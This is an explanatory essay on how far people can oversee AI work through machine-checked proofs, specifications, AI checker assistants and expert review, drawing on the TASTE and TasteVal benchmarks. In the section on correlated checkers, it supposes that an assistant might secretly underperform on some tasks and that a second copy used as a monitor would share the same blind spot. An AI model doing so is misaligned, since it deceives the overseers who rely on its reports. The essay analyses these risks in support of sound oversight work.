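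The proofs cover 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that each program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Testing could never establish this, because there are more than 10²⁴ different inputs of just ten bytes, too many for engineers to try. The proofs therefore give a stronger assurance than the drone's 3,000 clean trials, after which it might still fail once in a thousand uses.

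A manager who read that Claude had "proved the libraries secure" could still be badly misled. Suppose a library meant to check passwords never crashes but mistakenly accepts every password. A proof that it never crashes would be correct, but anyone could log in. The 123 libraries may contain logic bugs of this kind, which the proofs don't cover. The proofs also apply only to the chosen test programs, and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux rather than to a physical computer.

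Differences between the model and the real system have already caused problems. According to Symbolic Software (2026), which criticised how the makers handled the matter, a formally verified cryptographic library gave users wrong outputs because of a bug in lower-level code it depended on. Writing on behalf of the makers in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) said that developers should state precisely what they have verified, against which specification and on what assumptions. This is good advice, but it helps only users who can understand the assumptions.

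A narrower statement can also be a sensible choice. *libshrincs* (2026), a software library for digital signatures, has a security proof written with language models. In the proof, an attacker must choose which message to forge before seeing the public key, while the standard definition of security lets the attacker see the key first. The developer explains that the weaker property is enough for how the library uses the signatures. It might not be enough in another product if a programmer copied the component there after reading that it had a machine-checked proof.

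Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. A bank that wants to verify its payment software no longer needs an overseer who can follow a proof, but it does need one who knows exactly what the software must never do.

AI can also help with the specification, though less reliably. ScienceToStartup reports that in one test, Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of programming problems, but only 81.3% passed a stricter check for equivalence to a reference version. Some of the rejected specifications may have been reasonable readings of a vague request. But if the person who made the request can't tell a reasonable reading from a wrong one, they are relying on the assistant again, so the regress continues.

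The company Succinct used Claude to verify the mathematics behind a system called VEIL. According to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a mistake in the part people had to check for themselves weakened one of the theorems. Claude proved the stronger version anyway, although the weaker one would have been easier. Succinct was fortunate, since a proof of the weaker version would also have passed.

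### Which questions can people state this exactly?

Overseers can state some of their questions precisely enough for a program to answer. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives an example from a blockchain, where users pay a fee for each transaction. The company proved that when the network carries out a transaction it has accepted, the user will be able to pay at least the fee. A manager with no knowledge of the code can understand this guarantee and see why it matters.

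Most tasks raise both exact questions and questions of judgement.

| System | A question a program could settle | A question it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Database agent | Does every deleted record have an identical copy that remains? | Will anybody need the records that had no copy? |
| Interceptor at a base | Can the software ever order fire outside the engagement zone? | Was the object really a mortar round? |
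| Loan model | Would the decision have been different without the missed phone bills? | Is it fair to count the bills against the applicant? |
| Research model | Does its code give the right answer to a known problem? | Is this the right experiment to run next? |

The questions in the middle column matter because limits on where a weapon can fire or what an agent can delete are among the most useful means of control, and a proof that a system can't exceed them is better than a promise that it won't. But an interceptor that never fires outside its zone can still shoot down a friendly aircraft inside it. To rule that out, someone would have to define a friendly aircraft in terms of radar signals, and the Patriot's programmers got a definition of that sort wrong.

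### What AI systems can't yet judge well

Much safety research falls in the right-hand column. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE* that it often involves forecasting risks from AI systems that don't exist yet. To detect deception, researchers have to work out what a model believes and intends. Neither task produces a result that a program can score.

Baig and colleagues wanted to know whether AI models could at least recognise good research proposals. They had a Claude model write proposals on AI safety questions and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the benchmark, the team kept the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart and came from researchers who felt strongly about their ratings. The model being tested sees both proposals in a pair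 and has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, against an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Tossing a coin for each pair would do at least as well as Fable 5 about once in 25 attempts, and Baig and colleagues could not distinguish most of the other models from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. But the results suggest that a model can lead at other kinds of work without being much good at judging these pairs.

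The researchers' own agreement was also low, at an estimated 53% before the discussions and filtering, which is barely better than chance. The 77% figure therefore describes how well people do on the clearest cases. Discussion did help, sometimes because one person had misread a proposal the first time.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum objected that *TASTE* tested neither the researchers nor Fable 5 fairly. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used little computation and could not search the web. More effort might well raise both scores. One could also object that the test measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points when it disagreed with them. That is possible, but if the experts' strongest preferences have any merit, a better judge should still agree with them much more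 often than chance.

AI does far better when each attempt produces a score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models chose experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the models interpreted the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score (2.3 times as efficient, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Both tests measure what researchers call taste, but in *TasteVal* the model can see after each experiment whether its idea worked. When an overseer has to approve a plan in advance, neither the overseer nor the assistant gets that feedback.

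Assistants can still help with questions of judgement by directing a person to the right place. Succinct used language models to build a tool that made it easier for its staff to review the definitions and theorems, and found most of the problems only after building it. This is one company's account, and controlled experiments are less encouraging. On average, people working with AI have done worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Unlike most of the assistants in those experiments, Succinct's tool left the verdict to the staff instead of recommending an answer.

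### When two checkers miss the same faults

If one assistant isn't reliable enough, a company might use two. Suppose each misses 10% of the faults in a system's work. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same faults, together they still miss 10%, as one assistant would alone.

Real checkers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose that 5% of all faults are of a kind that no current model recognises, and that each assistant also misses some of the others at random, so that it misses 10% of all faults in total.

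| How the assistants' mistakes are related | Faults that two assistants miss | Faults that ten assistants miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | About one in ten billion |
| All share a blind spot for 5% of faults | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All fail on the same cases | 10% | 10% |

If the assistants share a blind spot, adding eight more hardly improves the result. It may well make the company more confident, though, because ten favourable reports look like strong evidence.

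AI systems are likely to share errors because many learn from similar data, and a company may use copies of one model both to do the work and to check it. The checking copy may then approve a fault for the same reason the other copy made it. Like the system it checks, an assistant might also secretly do worse work on some tasks, and a second copy would presumably do the same.

A company can measure how often two AI assistants miss the same faults by planting faults in the work they check. If the first assistant misses 10 out of 100, a second that is equally accurate and errs independently should catch about nine of those 10. If it catches only one, the second check adds little to the first. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, and the test can't cover kinds of fault that nobody has thought of.

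Proof checkers come closer to independence. A presentation by the project that develops the Lean language (Lean, 2026) notes that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The three programs that Go Check Yourself used on the invariant subspace proof are each written in a different programming language, so they are unlikely to share a bug. But all three received the same formal statement and would have accepted it even if it had been the wrong one, so the auditors also had to examine the statement.

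A person and an assistant can also come to make the same errors, even if their weaknesses differ at first. A reviewer who reads the assistant's report first may check only the parts of the work it flags and, because of automation bias, miss the same problems the assistant missed. The 1% figure applies only if the reviewer examines the work separately, which takes longer and requires more of the understanding that the assistant was supposed to replace.

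### Is it enough to understand the assistant's report?

Suppose the database manager approves the agent's changes every night after reading the assistant's report, and knows nothing else about the agent. The tracing condition requires someone in a position to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and who accepts responsibility for them. It is not obvious whether this manager qualifies.

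One answer is that they can, because the condition doesn't specify how a person has to learn about a system. Generals learn about their weapons from engineers and staff officers, and aren't expected to repeat the tests themselves. If the report is accurate, and the manager learns from it that the agent can delete any customer's record and that the backups last for 30 days, then the manager knows what the agent can do and what could go wrong. A machine-checked proof that the agent never deletes the last copy of a record would help further. The manager wouldn't need to follow the proof, as long as they understood its conclusion and its assumptions about the database.

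The opposite answer is that the manager understands the report but not the agent. If the report is wrong, the manager has no way to notice. A general who receives bad advice can question the officer who gave it, and a court can hold the officer to account, but nobody can do that to the assistant. The arrangement resembles the case of the drone that killed a farmer, except that here the assistant has the knowledge and the manager is responsible. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would let a group of people combine knowledge and responsibility, but an assistant isn't a person and can't accept a share of the responsibility.

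The first answer seems right when the manager has good grounds for trusting this kind of report. For example, the manager might understand the theorem that a kernel has checked, or colleagues might have planted faults and counted how many the assistant found. The answer is much less convincing when the assistant reports that a plan for safety research is sound, because the best evidence so far is that models judge such plans only a little better than chance. A manager who has read those results and approves the plan on the assistant's word alone is not in a position to understand the plan's effects. If the plan goes wrong, the manager's responsibility may trace back to the decision to rely on the assistant, much as a drunk driver's responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.
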